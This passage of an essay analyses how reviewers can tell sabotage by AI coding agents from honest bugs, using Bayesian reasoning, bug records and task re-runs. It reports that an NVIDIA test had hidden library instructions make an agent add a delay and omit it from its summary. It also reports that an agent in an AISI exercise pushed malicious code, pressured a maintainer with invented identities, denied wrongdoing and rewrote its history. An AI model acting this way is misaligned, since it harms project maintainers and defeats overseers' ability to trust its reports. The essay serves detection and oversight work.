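A single bug is weak evidence of sabotage. If the reviewer has seen only the change that contains it, the probability of sabotage rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the reviewer has also seen 99 clean changes, the probability falls to 0.01%, because a saboteur of this kind would normally have left about five bugs in 100 changes.

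The result depends heavily on the innocent rate. At 0.92%, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4, the same five bugs multiply the odds of sabotage by only about 87, which gives a probability of 8%. If every change involved threads, as in *CONCUR*, an honest agent might introduce seven bugs in 100 changes, so five would be no reason for suspicion.

The calculation also treats the bugs as independent. If an agent misunderstood one library and repeated the mistake five times, the five bugs provide little more evidence than one would, so a reviewer should count causes instead of bugs.

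### Missed bugs and careful saboteurs

Reviewers can only count the bugs they find. Suppose they catch 19.4% of concurrency bugs, whoever wrote them. If a saboteur plants five in 100 changes, reviewers will find about one. Finding it multiplies the odds of sabotage by about four, which raises the probability from 0.1% to only 0.4%.

Known bugs are weaker evidence of sabotage if planted bugs are harder to find than accidental ones. Suppose reviewers find half of the accidental bugs but only a tenth of the planted ones. An honest agent then has a known bug in 0.25% of its changes, and a saboteur in 0.5%. Five known bugs in 100 changes multiply the odds of sabotage by about 25 instead of 1,230, so its probability is 2.5%. If reviewers found only a twentieth of the planted bugs, both kinds of agent would have known bugs at the same rate, and the count would not help tell them apart.

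The assumed 5% also favors the reviewer, since a saboteur may need only one failure in the right place. Suppose an agent makes honest mistakes in 0.5% of its changes and plants a bug in another 0.1%. Comparing bug rates is impractical here, because even reviewers who find every bug and know the honest rate exactly would need about 41,000 changes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Better tests find more of the planted bugs and bring the recorded rates closer to the true ones, which makes counts more informative. This is another reason to test with randomly chosen thread orders.

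### Carelessness looks the same

Even with better tests, bug counts also can't distinguish a saboteur from an honest agent that is equally bad at concurrent code. Suppose one agent in 100 is careless and introduces bugs at the saboteur's rate of 5%. Among 100,000 agents, 1,000 are careless, and about 180 of those have exactly five bugs in 100 changes. The 18 saboteurs and about 14 unlucky agents of ordinary skill have the same count, so the probability that an agent with five bugs is a saboteur falls to about 8%.

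Distinguishing a saboteur from a careless agent takes evidence that is common after sabotage and rare after an honest mistake. More bugs don't help, because both kinds of agent produce them equally often. Suppose half of the saboteurs give a provably false account of what they changed, but only one honest agent in 200 does. Among the agents with five bugs, nine saboteurs and about one honest agent would then have given a false account, so the probability of sabotage for an agent with five bugs and a false account is about 90%.

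An agent's claim that a test failure is unrelated to its change is much weaker evidence of sabotage, even if the claim is wrong. Agents in the *FeatureArc* benchmark routinely made this claim, so it hardly distinguishes a saboteur from an ordinary agent. User accusations are also weak evidence, as the case of Claude's degraded answers in 2025 showed.

### An agent that followed somebody else's instructions

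The person or agent that writes a harmful change may not be the one who intended the harm. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a demonstration by the company's security testers on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A developer asked the agent to change a greeting in a small program that used a library the testers had tampered with. The library gave the agent hidden instructions, and the agent added a five-minute delay to the program without mentioning the delay in its summary.

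A five-minute delay is too long to mistake for normal variation in running time once someone runs the program, but a reviewer who read only the summary would have had no reason to look for one. The false summary is therefore the more important part of the demonstration. Comparing it with the changed lines would have exposed both the delay and the attempt to hide it. A second AI's summary of the changes can't reliably replace this comparison, because the hidden instructions were also meant to influence such a summary.

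NVIDIA reported the problem to OpenAI, which concluded that it did not significantly increase the risk that a compromised library already poses. OpenAI has a point, since such a library can run its own code. But the agent makes the source of the harm harder to trace. The change history lists the agent as the author, and a team that replaced the agent but kept the library would have the same problem. To find the real source, an investigator needs a record of everything the agent read before it wrote the code.

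NVIDIA recommends pinning each library to an exact version, protecting the files that contain an agent's instructions, and watching for unexpected changes to those files. These measures also leave evidence. If an instruction file changed during the agent's work and no developer changed it, an investigator can start with that change.

### An agent that denied its code was malicious

In the summer of 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 122 runs in which models attempted a cybersecurity exercise with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's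 Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed the malicious change and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. According to The Hacker News, which summarizes AISI's longer technical report, the agent also denied that the code was malicious and rewrote the history of its changes. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

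This code was a deliberate attack, not an intermittent defect, but the agent's behaviour afterwards shows which evidence investigators can rely on when an agent denies wrongdoing. The project's public page contained the agent's denial, a supporting comment from an account the agent controlled, and an edited history. An outsider who saw only that page could have mistaken the attack for a misunderstanding. AISI also had transcripts of the runs, which the agent could not edit, and used them to reconstruct what had happened.

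AISI can't yet tell from the transcripts when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it thought it was in a fictional test. The Hacker News reports that the agent ruled out one attack because it could cause real harm, but that shortly before proposing the malicious change, it concluded the website was probably real. The investigators also saw only summaries of its reasoning, which may leave out or distort what influenced its decision.

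The agent clearly meant to deceive the maintainer, since it invented people for that purpose, but it was trying to complete the exercise. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or given it a reason to harm this project, so a reviewer looking only for someone who wanted to damage the project would not have found one. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed.

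The ten runs out of 122 can't serve as the prior probability that a coding agent is a saboteur, because all came from one exercise under conditions that differ from public use. AISI also says that most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Agents in normal use could be far less likely to behave this way. The estimate of one in 1,000 has no better basis, so a reviewer should check whether a decision would change with a prior ten times higher or lower. With five bugs, the probability of sabotage is about 93% if the prior is one in 100 and about 11% if it is one in 10,000.

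### fast16: wrong answers from correct programs

A saboteur can also leave a program's source code alone and alter its results as it runs. *fast16* (2026), from SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, describes software from 2005 that did this to programs for precise engineering calculations. The software made small, systematic changes to the results and spread through a network so that other computers in the same place would give the same wrong answers.

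An engineer who noticed a strange result would probably have suspected a wrong input or a poor model of the physical process. Repeating the calculation on another computer could have made the result seem more reliable, because that computer might have had the same software. According to SentinelLABS, a check on a separate system would have exposed the error. As with FirstEnergy's backup server, a second machine helps only if it doesn't have the same fault as the first.

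The wrong results fast16 produced were easy to mistake for an accident, but the program itself showed intent. It contained code to spread, hide, and change the calculations of particular kinds of program, and nobody writes such code by mistake. By contrast, a missing lock may cause a dramatic failure, but finding it gives the investigator little evidence of intent.

Fast16 was sabotage, but its exact purpose is still unclear. SentinelLABS found likely targets by searching old software for the code patterns that fast16 looked for. The best matches were three programs used for work such as crash tests, structural analysis and water modeling. One of them, LS-DYNA, also appears in public reports about research in Iran relevant to nuclear weapons. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis, also lists LS-DYNA as a likely target but notes that it has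 no solid evidence. Nobody has shown publicly which calculations fast16 altered or what damage followed.

A copy of the software had been in a public malware collection for nearly ten years, and almost no antivirus program flagged it. Investigators recognized its importance only in 2026, which is another reason not to assume that the few known sabotage cases are the only ones.

### Records that help to judge intent

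Four kinds of record can supply the evidence that bug counts lack. Each is useful only if the suspected author can't alter it.

| Record | What would suggest sabotage | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | A plan to add the defect or hide it | Reasoning may be incomplete, and its silence proves little |
| What the agent read | Instructions to add or conceal something | A log may omit files that other software wrote |
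| Full history of changes | False descriptions, rewritten versions | Honest developers also tidy their history |
| Who benefits | Failures that repeatedly serve one party | Many people may benefit from an accident |

Finding a plan to leave out a lock in an agent's reasoning log nearly settles the question of intent, but an investigator learns much less from finding no plan, because the agent may have kept it out of the log. In the NVIDIA demonstration, hidden instructions told the agent not to mention the delay, even in its reasoning.

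The history should include versions that the author later replaced, since these show what the author tried to remove. It should also show which tests the author ran. An agent is more suspicious if it repeatedly ran the one test that could expose a race, saw it fail and submitted the change without mentioning the failure than if it never ran the test. The XZ project's history contained innocent explanations for memory errors that the backdoor had caused, so an investigator needs to check explanations against the code.

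Investigators of the 2003 blackout did not study the alarm software's change history, so they could not have noticed a suspicious pattern in one programmer's changes.

Asking who benefits from a defect is most useful when its effect is narrow. Code that alters only certain engineering calculations points to someone interested in those calculations. A race condition that occasionally crashes a popular service harms many people and benefits nobody in particular, so considering motive helps little. Motive can also mislead. Anthropic had a plausible motive to give worse answers, since doing so could improve efficiency, but it attributed the worse answers to bugs.

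### Giving the agent the same task again

An investigator can also test an AI agent in a way that is impossible with a human programmer, by restoring the code to its earlier state and giving 100 fresh copies of the agent the same task, instructions and files.

If the agent leaves out the lock in 30 of the 100 attempts, this model often makes this mistake on this task, and the original change deserves no special suspicion. If all 100 attempts include the lock, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the usual rate of the mistake. The original omission is then unusual, though it could still be an accident.

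The investigator can then remove one influence at a time. If the defect appears in most attempts with a particular library installed and in none without it, the library is the probable source. In the NVIDIA demonstration, this comparison would have pointed to the tampered library even if nobody had found the hidden instructions.

The experiment has two weaknesses. A model that tends to plant such bugs would also plant them in the repeated attempts, so a high rate shows that the behaviour is usual for the model but doesn't show that it is innocent. Comparing it with a different model helps, although two models can introduce such bugs by accident at different rates, as the two Claude models did. The agent may also behave differently if it recognizes the test, so the repeated attempts should resemble the original work as closely as possible.

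### Repairing defects without judging intent

A team can repair a defect, and search for similar ones, without knowing whether anyone planted it. An accusation takes a long time to prove and does harm if it is wrong. Under the assumptions that gave a 55% probability, nearly half of the accused would be innocent.

Many other precautions also make sense without knowing whether a defect was planted. If an agent introduces concurrency bugs in 5% of its changes, ten times the rate of its peers, the team has good reason to require extra review of its changes to concurrent code, whether the agent is careless or malicious.

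Reviewing the agent's other changes can be worth the cost even when sabotage is unlikely. Suppose the review costs $5,000 and would prevent a loss of $1 million if the agent was a saboteur. It is worth doing if the probability of sabotage exceeds 0.5%. In the first table of probabilities, three bugs in 100 changes are enough to justify the review, although the probability of sabotage is still only about 1%. The review will probably also find some honest mistakes.

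This approach would be easier to follow if projects accepted more repairs for faults that have not yet caused a failure. Wu and Lu recommend this for serious weaknesses that a later change could turn into real bugs. These repairs give reviewers more work and sometimes slow the code, so a project can't accept all of them. A race in widely used code is a good candidate, because waiting for someone to reproduce it helps a saboteur who chose it for its rarity.

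The main objection to ignoring intent is that a saboteur can keep trying without consequence if the team fixes each bug and forgets who wrote it. The team can avoid this by recording the author, cause and circumstances of every bug, and it doesn't have to accuse anyone after the first one. For an AI agent, the record should include the exact model version and the agent's instructions, because thousands of copies may be working under different names.

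Intent matters most when it changes where the team has to look. If there is good evidence of deliberate concealment, the team has to check the agent's other changes, other agents that received the same instructions, and any tests or records the agent could have altered.
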